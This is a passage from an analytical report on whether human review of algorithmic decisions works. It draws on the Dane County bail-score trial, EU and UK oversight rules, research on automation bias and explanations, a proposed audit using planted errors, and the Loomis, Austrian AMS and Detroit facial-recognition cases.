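The studies of judges and hotline staff compared existing records, but Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a more direct test. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, it provided the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial score described earlier, in a randomly selected half of first hearings. In the other half, the court commissioner, the judicial officer who ran the hearing, decided without it. The commissioner could release a person on a signature, with no money to pay, or demand cash bail. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which describes the trial's design, the commissioner had information beyond the score and its inputs.

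Random selection solves part of the selective labels problem, and the arithmetic is simple. Take two groups of 1,000 defendants, one with scores and one without. In each group, let *N* be the unknown number who would commit a new crime if released on a signature, *B* the number who get cash bail, and *M* the number released on a signature who then commit a crime. The *M* people are the ones the commissioner missed. Cash bail went to the other *N* − *M* people who would have offended, so it was unnecessary for *B* − (*N* − *M*) people. Adding the missed offenders to the unnecessary bail gives:

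**total errors = 2*M* + *B* − *N***

Nobody knows *N*, but because the cases that came with scores were chosen at random, it should be about the same in both groups and cancel out when researchers subtract one group's error total from the other's. Suppose commissioners without the scores set cash bail for 300 people and missed 150 offenders, while those with the scores set it for 320 and missed 140. Both groups then have 600 − *N* errors, so the scores would have changed some decisions without making them more accurate.

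In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the latest analysis of the trial, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of bail decisions. The score alone would have done worse than the human, mainly by recommending cash bail for more people who didn't need it. No case in the trial was decided by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. They still concluded that human decisions were preferable if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime.

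This analysis used interim data from 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. But a separate final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion about the scores. It found that commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a high score for new crime (5 out of 6), the share released on a signature fell from 58% to 45%. Yet 28% of defendants in the group with scores committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed hearings, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

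Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score did not separate risky defendants from safe ones well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail also seemed to have little effect, because only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the commissioner's decision. If that is right, even perfect overrides could not have changed outcomes much.

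Dane County's results seem to contradict the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm, but differences between the algorithms may explain this. The mid-Atlantic city built its score from local cases and updated it several times, and the score performed nearly as well as more sophisticated models. Dane County's score had a higher *e* in the formula, so there were more errors for a human to correct. Results from one county therefore can't show whether judges elsewhere should follow their scores.

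### What the reviews conclude

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most a modest effect on real pretrial and sentencing decisions. They find little sign that judges rely too much on the scores. In Virginia, the score's influence declined over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were becoming dependent on it.

Earlier reviews are slightly more hopeful but rest on weaker studies. A 2019 review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies and found that the odds of imprisonment were 37% lower when agencies used risk assessments (odds ratio 0.63). If courts had previously imprisoned half of all defendants, that would mean a drop to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the reviewers rated the evidence as weak. A 2024 review of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools affected racial disparities,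 and it also found few good studies.

Simulations have shown much larger potential gains. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a machine-learning algorithm could reduce pretrial crime, measured mainly by missed hearings, by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These estimates assume that courts follow the algorithm's ranking, but real judges can ignore it.

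Ashesh Rambachan used the same data to estimate that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes when predicting defendants' behaviour. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases in which judges made such mistakes would improve outcomes. It was less clear whether an algorithm should replace every human decision, because that depended on how one weighs detention against crime.

### Does near-constant agreement mean that nobody is checking?

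Green reports that regulatory guidance from the Article 29 Working Party and the ICO treats decisions as solely automated if humans agree with the algorithm too often. An agency could easily calculate the rate of agreement from its own records, and this would catch an official who approves everything without reading it.

But it would also catch the perfect reviewer in the earlier example, who agreed with the software 98% of the time. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who overrode 18% of recommendations, would pass easily, although most of them did worse than the algorithm. Requiring a minimum number of overrides could also create errors. Suppose software is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and an agency tells its staff to override at least 5% of outputs. Even if they find all 20 errors, they will have to override 30 correct outputs to reach 50, which leaves 30 errors instead of 20.

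In the Dane County trial, human decisions matched the score's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the commissioner saw it and in 69.9% when the commissioner did not, according to counts in a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues. Most of the agreement therefore came from the human and the algorithm reaching the same result independently, not from deference.

Green objects to the regulators' approach for a different reason, arguing that if policymakers distrust an algorithm so much that they want officials to override it regularly, they should improve it, or stop using it if they can't. The same applies if the algorithm ignores something essential to the decision. Asking for overrides makes a flawed system look safe, while the evidence suggests that officials will often override the wrong cases.

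The argument for fixing the software is convincing when many overrides have the same cause. The INSS could add the missing check for farm work to its software, and Allegheny County could repair its database queries. Staff would take longer to correct the same fault one case at a time, and they would miss some of the people affected.

But some overrides depend on facts that no programmer could have prepared for, such as what a caller says about a particular child, so an algorithm that is useful for most families can still need a human for the rest. Agencies also need some protection from faults they haven't discovered yet. Allegheny County's staff were already resisting wrong scores while the fault remained, and a sudden rise in overrides could help an agency find such a fault sooner. Green's argument is strongest against agencies that know what is wrong with an algorithm and use human oversight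 as a reason not to fix it.

An agency that wants to know whether its officials are deferring to an algorithm could borrow the Dane County design and hide the algorithm's output from them in a random sample of cases. If officials agree with it 99% of the time when they see it but only 75% when they don't, they are probably accepting many recommendations they would not have reached themselves. This test would take extra staff time, since officials would have to decide the sampled cases from scratch. The agency would still have to check some of the disagreements to find out whether the officials or the algorithm was right.

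## Whether the conditions for meaningful review improve decisions

The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city were free to override the algorithm, and most made worse decisions than it did. Policies that call for "meaningful" review require more than the freedom to override. Green drew three conditions from them: authority to disagree with the algorithm, an understanding of how it works, and independent consideration of all the relevant information.

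Green doubted that the conditions for meaningful review would improve decisions. Officials in most high-stakes settings already have the authority to override algorithms, and Green argued that they tend to use it badly. Explaining an algorithm to people seemed to make them worse at spotting its mistakes. Independent judgement would help, but Green thought it difficult or even impossible to achieve once officials have seen an algorithm's advice.

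### The conditions in current rules

Regulators and legislators have kept building on the same conditions. The UK government adviser Tom Crick explains in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people overseeing a high-risk system to know its limitations, stay aware of automation bias and, where appropriate, be able to disregard, override or stop an output. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, so agencies do not yet have to comply with Article 14.

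Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists five criteria for meaningful human involvement (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while this can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, have suitable training, and take account of the data and factors behind it. Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

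The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets similar standards for review on request. The reviewer should have all the data and original facts that the system used, and should consider any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation must normally respond within a month, whereas Article 20 of Brazil's LGPD sets no deadline. Consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

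In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee also wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick). It wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view without simply being shaped by the system's output. Its recommendations do not bind the government.

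| Condition | AI Act, Article 14 | ICO draft guidance | Joint Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to disagree | Able to disregard, override or stop an output | Discretion and authority to change the decision | Independent |
| Understanding | Knows the system's limitations | Trained in its logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Sufficiently informed |
| Considering all the information | Aware of automation bias | Takes account of the relevant data and factors | Reaches a view that the output has not simply shaped |

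Nearly all of these criteria describe the reviewer or the procedure, so an agency could satisfy them with reviewers who create more errors than they correct. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. If the clock was wrong, however, the manager might not discover the error from its records. Asking the employee would work better, but the example does not include that step.

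### What authority does to the error rate

Reviewers can't correct decisions without the authority to change them. According to the EDPS, some local managers in Poland discouraged or even prohibited caseworkers from overriding the unemployment profiles, although they formally had the final say. The EDPS also cites the exams regulator Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020 after the pandemic had disrupted schooling. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

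However, giving reviewers the authority to override an algorithm can, by itself, make decisions worse. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases, and reviewers can override it but can't tell which outputs are wrong. If they override 20% of outputs at random, their catch rate and wrongful override rate are both 20%. In every 1,000 cases, they correct 20 errors and create 180, so the error rate rises from 10% to 26%. This is an extreme example, but many of the bail judges seem to have chosen their overrides no better than at random.

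A measure that only makes officials more willing to disagree will raise both rates in this way. To improve decisions, a measure has to help officials tell wrong outputs from right ones. Allegheny County's hotline staff could resist faulty scores because the family's records and the caller helped them recognize the errors.

That is a reason to combine authority with better evidence, not to take the authority away. Officials also need protection when they use that authority. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without reviewing them properly, partly because managers set targets for the number issued. Officials who stopped to investigate a notice would have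 helped the recipient but fallen short of their target.

### Explanations that made people trust wrong outputs

Many policies try to meet the second condition, understanding, by having the system explain its outputs. Green cites experiments from 2019 to 2021 against this idea. In one, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with help from a model that could highlight the words behind its prediction. People trusted the predictions more when they saw highlighted words, even if the researchers had chosen the words at random. The random highlights looked like reasons, and participants could not tell that they were unrelated to how the model worked.

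Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people advice on judging the tone of product reviews and answering law school admission questions. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not help them use it better. In the formula, explanations lowered both the wrongful override rate and the catch rate.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the effect of transparency by asking participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Only some participants could see how the model calculated its predictions. The model badly overpriced unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting these mistakes, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them from how unusual the apartment was.

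These participants were mostly members of the public recruited online, with little at stake. But professionals can make the same mistake. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Their accuracy fell significantly when they received a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

Later research suggests that the kind of explanation matters. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when they made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze unaided. This may account for some of the earlier disappointing results, since highlighting a word in a hotel review doesn't show whether the review is fake. However, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found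 that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, and that explanations made no significant difference.

A benefit agency could apply the maze result quite easily. Suppose its software recommends refusing the woman who lost her job and gives the reason that last year's tax record shows a salary above the limit. The official can compare that with her dismissal letter in a minute. A message that gives her a fraud score of 8 out of 10, based on her age, district and work history, might sound just as reasonable, but it contains nothing the official could check and find wrong.

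Officials also need to understand what an output means in general, which is a more modest requirement than understanding the reasons for each one. Courts in the Basque Country use a score that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS cites reports that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the score and were unsure how to use it in their decisions. A judge who doesn't know what a high score predicts can't sensibly agree or disagree with it. Teaching officials what the scores mean seems worthwhile even if explaining each individual score would not help.

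### Getting an independent judgement

The third condition asks officials to weigh everything themselves, but instructions alone have often failed to make them do so. Green cites a 2010 research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that automation bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify a system's output. Experience doesn't reliably prevent it either. In a 2023 study described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both inexperienced and experienced radiologists.

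A better proposal from reformers is to make officials record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's output. Green accepts that this can improve decisions, citing experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues and by Green and Chen. It also comes closest to the independent view that the Joint Committee wanted. Officials can still change their minds after seeing the output, but the agency will have a record of what they thought without it.

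The preliminary decision also shows which cases deserve a second look, namely those where the official and the algorithm disagree. The official in the earlier example is right 80% of the time. If an algorithm is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, their mistakes are unrelated, and each case has two possible outcomes, they will disagree in 260 cases. The official will be right in 80 of these and the algorithm in 180.

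Suppose the agency sends only those 260 cases to a second official, who gets 90% of them right. That leaves 26 errors among the disputed cases, plus the 20 cases in which the first official made the same mistake as the algorithm. The total of 46 wrong decisions is less than half as many as the algorithm would make alone. The arrangement would still beat the algorithm if the second official got only about 70% of the disputed cases right.

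Shared mistakes reduce the benefit. If the first official and the algorithm relied on the same outdated records and both got 60 of the 100 cases wrong, 82 wrong decisions would remain even with a second official who was right 90% of the time. The greater drawback is that the first official has to decide all 1,000 cases from scratch, which uses up most of the time the software was supposed to save. An agency might therefore reserve this method for decisions that could take away someone's home or liberty.

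The AI Act already requires a second reviewer in one situation. Under Article 14, at least two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Separate confirmation matters because a reviewer who knows that a colleague has accepted a match has one more reason to accept it too.

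### Changing the conditions reviewers work in

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions for effective oversight, which the EDPS adopts. Reviewers need a practical way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning they want to reduce the risks to the people affected. The first three largely match Green's list. The fourth explains why the JRC's hiring and lending professionals could understand that a model might discriminate and still put their employer's interests first.

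Most of these conditions are beyond a reviewer's control. Johann Laux (2024), in work that Crick summarises, argues that whether oversight is real or ceremonial depends on the competence, information, incentives and capacity of the institution around the reviewer. This argument is the strongest reply to the evidence against human review. Polish caseworkers were short of time and afraid of their supervisors, so their record can't show how well they would have reviewed cases with half an hour for each one and a manager who welcomed questions.

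The most obvious change is to give reviewers more time, and how much they need depends on the task. The EDPS points out that a reviewer can quickly confirm that a photo shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. An agency that can pay for 16 proper reviews a day might do better to choose those 16 claims carefully than to have the official skim 40. But the other 24 would then be solely automated decisions, which an EU agency can make only if a law authorises them, and under the ICO's draft, reviewing the 16 would not count as review of the rest. Skimming all 40 may therefore look more compliant while catching fewer errors.

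Reviewers also need someone to act on what they find. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers, starting with a real-time layer in which a reviewer corrects individual outputs. In the systemic layer, other people look for patterns across many cases and repair or retrain the software, or change how staff use it. A compliance layer covers the enforcement of legal and contractual duties. At Brazil's INSS, adding the missing check for farm work would have belonged to the systemic layer.

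The same framework describes three levels of success. At the lowest, humans take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next, they detect its errors and decide whether to override it. At the highest, called synergy, human and system together do better than either alone. An agency would have to say which level it expects from its reviewers, because each requires different evidence. If the software sends an unusual claim to staff, for instance, they only have to decide it well, not spot an error by the software.

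Researchers have tested some of these measures on officials, but much of the support for others comes from elsewhere:

| Measure | Evidence | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to override | Judges' overrides mostly did harm; Allegheny staff resisted wrong scores | Officials |
| Explanations | Often raised trust in wrong advice; can help if they make checking easier | Mostly members of the public, and 220 clinicians |
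| Warning that a model may discriminate | Those warned followed it as readily as a fair one | Human resources and banking professionals |
| Training | Reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it | Users of many kinds of automated system |
| Deciding before seeing the output | Can improve decisions | Members of the public |
| More time | Time pressure can worsen automation bias | Studied mainly in aviation |
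| Supervisor's approval for overrides | Staff still resisted wrong scores, but nobody isolated the effect of approval | Officials in Allegheny County |

The most promising measure in the table, having reviewers decide before they see the software's output, still needs a trial with officials. The people in the experiments didn't have a backlog, a manager, or years of making the same kind of decision. A caseworker who faces these pressures might start entering careless first answers just to see the software's recommendation. An agency could test whether this happens by trying the method in a randomly chosen half of its offices.

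### An audit with a pass mark

Green's objection that oversight policies have no clear goal or measure of success also applies to most of these proposals, and their criteria are little help if nobody can tell whether a reviewer meets them. Participants in an ICO roundtable on automated recruitment said a key challenge was demonstrating that human involvement was not tokenistic. A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

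The ICO's audit toolkit, *Human review*, comes closer to a measure. Under it, organisations should document how they sample cases, how many they test, what accuracy they are aiming for and how far results may fall short, though they set the numbers themselves. They should also log each override and the reasons for it. The toolkit includes "mystery shopping" as an option, in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

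A benefit agency could estimate *e* and *w* from a sample of its claims. Suppose its officials review 100,000 claims a year, each with a software recommendation to grant or refuse. The agency draws 1,000 of these claims at random. Two experienced officials decide each one separately, with as much time as they need and without seeing the software's recommendation or the original reviewer's decision. If they disagree, a third official decides. The agency treats the resulting decisions as correct. It compares them with the software's recommendations to get *e*, and with the original reviewers' decisions on claims where the software was correct to get *w*.

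The random sample also contains errors that reviewers should have caught, but perhaps too few to measure the catch rate reliably. If the software were wrong in only 2% of cases, the sample would contain about 20 errors, and a catch rate based on so few could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The agency therefore plants 200 more. It prepares realistic files for invented claimants, works out the correct answer to each, and attaches a wrong recommendation. One file might contain a dismissal letter that contradicts the tax record, and another an altered payslip that the software has missed. The agency mixes the files into the reviewers' ordinary work over a year and removes them before any payment or letter goes out.

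Under the formula, reviewers must correct more errors than they create to pass. Poor reviewers could look useful by chance in a sample, so reviewers should pass even when cautious estimates are used. The table uses invented results and takes the end of each 95% margin of error that is less favourable to the reviewers.

| | What the audit found | Measured value | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
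| Software's error rate, *e* | 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong | 10% | 8.1% |
| Wrongful override rate, *w* | 18 of 900 correct outputs spoiled | 2% | 2.9% |
| Catch rate, *c* | 100 of 200 planted errors caught | 50% | 43% |

On the measured values, reviewers correct 50 errors in every 1,000 claims and create 18. On the cautious values they correct about 35 and create about 27, so they pass. If they had instead spoiled 36 of the 900 correct outputs, the measured values would still look good, with 50 errors corrected and 36 created. But the cautious values would be 35 corrected and 49 created. The reviewers would fail, at least until a larger sample settled the question. (Taking the worst end of all three margins at once is stricter than a statistician would need to be, but it is easy to explain and puts the burden of proof on the agency.)

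The audit would take a noticeable but manageable amount of time. Reviewing 100,000 claims for 12 minutes each takes 20,000 hours. At half an hour per claim, two officials would spend a total of 1,000 hours on the random sample, adding about 5%. Preparing the planted files would take additional time.

If planted errors are too obvious, reviewers will catch a larger share of them than of real errors. The agency can check for this using the random sample, which contains about 100 real errors. If reviewers caught half of the planted errors but only 20 of the 100 real ones, the agency should use the lower rate, and the reviewers would then correct 20 errors for every 18 they created. The test can also be unfair to reviewers, because a good official might have phoned the claimant, and an invented claimant can't answer.

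Staff who know about the test may watch more closely. The agency should still tell them that it plants errors, because secret tests would damage trust, but it should not tell them which files are planted. With only one planted file in every 500, reviewers would not see noticeably more errors than usual. The agency should also promise not to use the results against individuals. Each reviewer in a team of 13 would see about 15 planted errors, far too few to rank them fairly, and a reviewer who feared a bad score might start overriding anything that looked odd.

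The agency should report wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately and decide in advance how much worse it considers one than the other. With planted files, unlike real claims, it can also prepare pairs that are identical except for the claimant's name, give them to different reviewers, and see whether they catch fewer wrongful refusals when the name suggests a minority background. If there were 100 errors for each group and reviewers caught 60 for one but only 30 for the other, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

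If reviewers fail, the agency should do more than ask them to try harder. It could change one thing at a time, such as the caseload or the order in which staff see the output, and repeat the audit to see whether *c* rises by enough to outweigh any rise in *w*. The ICO's toolkit suggests preparing a fallback in case reviewers find a serious problem with the system, and returning to manual decisions if automated ones fall below the accepted level. An agency could also run a version of this audit before adopting an algorithm.

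Green is right that the policies lack a measure of success, but an agency could supply one for benefit claims. Measuring success is harder where the law gives officials discretion, because two experienced officials might disagree without either being wrong. In such cases, an audit should count as errors only decisions the law does not allow.

Bail decisions are even harder to test, because nobody can know in advance whether a defendant will return to court. A court could plant a false conviction in a test file to learn whether judges notice bad data, much as faulty database queries showed whether Allegheny County's staff did. But it would need something like Dane County's randomised trial to find out whether judges improve on a score calculated from correct data.

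## How oversight rules can protect flawed systems and shift blame

Most oversight policies let an agency promise human review without first testing whether its reviewers catch errors. Green's second argument is about the consequences of that promise.

When an agency wants to use an algorithm, critics may object that it is inaccurate, biased or too rigid. The agency replies that an official will make the final decision. That seems to answer every objection, so the criticism weakens and the agency adopts the algorithm without fixing it. When the algorithm later harms someone, the agency and the company that built it can blame the official for not noticing the problem.

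Green thinks people fairly easily see through the crudest version of this, in which an agency escapes a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign them. After critics pointed out this loophole, some regulators, including Canada's privacy commissioner, stopped calling for such bans. Promises of discretion or "meaningful" review sound more reasonable and attract less suspicion. Allegheny County, for example, wrote that its child welfare screening tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their own judgement. Later research partly supported the county, finding that staff did resist faulty scores and narrow the tool's racial gap. But the county had cited staff discretion as a safeguard before researchers published those results.

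Green also argues that oversight policies would reduce the accountability of agency leaders and vendors even if human review were reliable. That seems too strong. A leader who had good evidence that reviewers would catch nearly all of an algorithm's errors would have decided reasonably to use it, and would deserve less blame for the errors that remained. The argument is much more convincing when nobody has tested the reviewers.

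### The Loomis case

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences, alleging that he drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge then received a background report with COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk of pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending.

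The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The prosecutor nevertheless cited them as factors in "determining the appropriate sentence". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including on supervision), and the risk scores. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision afterwards.

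Loomis appealed, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), but it had several concerns about the scores. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how much each factor counted. Nobody had yet completed a study of how well the scores worked for people in Wisconsin. An analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, had found that COMPAS was far more likely to overrate the risk of Black defendants than of white ones, although Northpointe disputed this.

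The court also worried that the scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular dangerous person. According to the state's corrections department, a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

The court answered the objection about secrecy by saying that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record that came with the scores, such as the entry for 12 previous arrests. Checking them would have let him correct a wrong number of arrests, but not argue that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight.

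For the remaining problems, the court relied on judges' discretion. It allowed them to consider a score when deciding whether to keep a low-risk offender out of prison, whether someone could be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to impose. But a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it must not be the deciding factor in the decision about supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

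Finally, the court required every background report with a COMPAS score to include written cautions about the trade secrecy, the use of group data, the possible racial disparity, the lack of a Wisconsin study, and the fact that Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

A judge would have trouble acting on these cautions. A judge warned that some studies suggest COMPAS overrates minority offenders would not know from the warning whether to treat a Black defendant's score of 8 as a 7, treat it as a 5 or ignore it. A similar warning did not prevent discrimination in the JRC's hiring and lending experiment.

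Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to explain COMPAS's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it. She also wrote that her court's lack of understanding of the tool had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. A trial judge given a page of cautions is unlikely to understand COMPAS better than the state's highest court did.

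### Whether a score can inform a sentence without determining it

Green considers the Loomis ruling contradictory. The court praised risk scores for improving decisions, but it defended their use in this case partly because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without them. Green argues that scores can improve sentences only if they change some of them, and that there is no reason to use scores if they are not allowed to change any.

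A risk score that is one factor among several will determine the outcome in some cases but not others. Suppose a judge rules out probation when the reasons against it add up to 10 points, and a high COMPAS score is worth 3. An offender whose crime and record are worth 4 points will get probation with or without the high score, and one with 12 points will go to prison either way. But an offender with 8 points will go to prison only because of the score.

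"Not determinative" could therefore mean that a score is never enough by itself, or that it never changes the result, which would make it useless. The first meaning fits the court's general rules better, since they let judges use scores to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" a score by weighing it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it by making the sentence depend on it.

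The finding that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the risk score concerned only his case. Appeal courts often uphold a decision because a disputed factor made no difference to it, without requiring that the factor never make a difference in later cases. Green's claim that the court allowed scores only if they change nothing therefore goes further than the ruling.

But the rules are still very hard to apply to the offender with 8 points. That person goes to prison because of the score, even though the rules forbid using a score to determine whether someone goes to prison. The judge could comply on paper by writing that the crime and the record independently support a prison sentence, which might be true even if they would have supported probation equally well. In a ProPublica news article on the ruling, the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin similarly said that, all else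 being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely.

The court also had weak evidence that the score had made no difference to Loomis's sentence. It relied on a statement the trial judge made after Loomis had challenged the sentence. At sentencing, the judge had named the risk tools among the reasons for ruling out probation. The judge may have been sincere, but Green cites experiments in which risk scores changed what people paid attention to without their noticing. Hiding the score in randomly chosen cases, as Dane County did, is a much better test of its influence than asking a judge whether it mattered.

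The ruling helped the vendor despite the court's reservations. Equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, under the heading "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", announced that the state could continue to use the tool. The company quoted the condition that judges observe the court's limitations and cautions, but a customer could still reasonably read the announcement as an endorsement by a court that had not been able to examine the product.

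### Austria's "second opinion"

In October 2018 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced plans for an algorithm to sort job seekers by their chances of finding work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) used technical and policy documents to reconstruct how the algorithm worked.

People with more than a 66% chance of working for at least three months of the next seven went into the high group. Those with less than a 25% chance of working for at least six months of the next two years went into the low group. Everyone else went into the middle group. The AMS planned to concentrate its spending on this group because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for the other two.

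One version of the model in the published documentation deducted 0.14 from the score of anyone recorded as female, and it counted caring for relatives against women but not men. The deduction could move a woman from the high group to the middle one, where she would get more help, or from the middle group to the low one, where she would get less. The AMS responded to criticism by saying that the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why a woman should lose access to training because employers treat women worse.

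Green gives the example of the AMS, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but responded to criticism by calling it a mere "second opinion" that an adviser would review. Both descriptions can be true, since a patient may want a second opinion precisely because it is accurate. But the AMS planned to make the tool compulsory for advisers from January 2021 and wanted it to direct money to the middle group, so it must have expected the scores to change who got help.

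The advisers' final say then became the main issue in a five-year legal dispute, which reached Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), and then returned to a lower court.

| Date | Who decided | Result | View of the advisers' final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Data protection authority | Banned the system from January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis | Internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but did not bind the AMS |
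| December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Annulled the ban | Advisers decided, so the decision was not automated |
| December 2023 | Verwaltungsgerichtshof | Overturned that judgment | A score can be an automated decision even if an adviser has the final say |
| September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Annulled the ban again | Advisers had real authority and could override the score |

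The 2023 judgment applied the SCHUFA ruling, in which a bank also made the final decision on a loan. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof accepted that training and guidelines might stop advisers from relying exclusively on the algorithm, but said the score could still be decisive. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established what other information advisers would use and how much weight they would give it.

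The trade news site PPC Land describes the safeguards that persuaded the lower court in 2025. Advisers had to interview each job seeker before assessing them, and were allowed or even required to depart from the score. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and offices tracked how often advisers made changes so that managers could step in if someone routinely accepted the scores.

The data protection authority had argued that scores could influence advisers through unconscious bias, and it cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The court replied that there were "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls.

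On paper, these safeguards were much better than those in Poland's job centres, where some managers had discouraged or prohibited overrides. But guidelines and training show only what the AMS told its advisers to do. The records of the advisers' corrections would have been better evidence of what they did, and the reasons PPC Land quotes include no override rate.

Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) had already abandoned its algorithm before the court decision that Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes as support for the tool's "continued use". According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the agency's head, Johannes Kopf, said the AMS had been forced to delete everything connected with the project in autumn 2020. Almost all of the roughly 2.5 million euros invested was lost, and Kopf said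 the AMS would not revive the system.

The Austrian case therefore only partly supports Green's argument. The promise that the algorithm would serve as a second opinion did not end what Allhutter and colleagues describe as a heated public debate, and a regulator stopped the system before its national launch. But the promise twice persuaded a court that the algorithm was lawful.

### The Detroit arrest and the "moral crumple zone"

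Green's main example of misplaced blame is the Detroit case in which police arrested a Black man solely because of a wrong facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system immediately blamed the police for a poor investigative process. The following year, the city's police chief said on national television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed "sloppy" investigative work. By then the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline.

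The chief had a point. Officers should not arrest someone based on a match alone, and Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The police department had adopted it despite opposition from many people, even though such software was known to perform poorly on Black faces and the city had the highest share of Black residents of any large American city.

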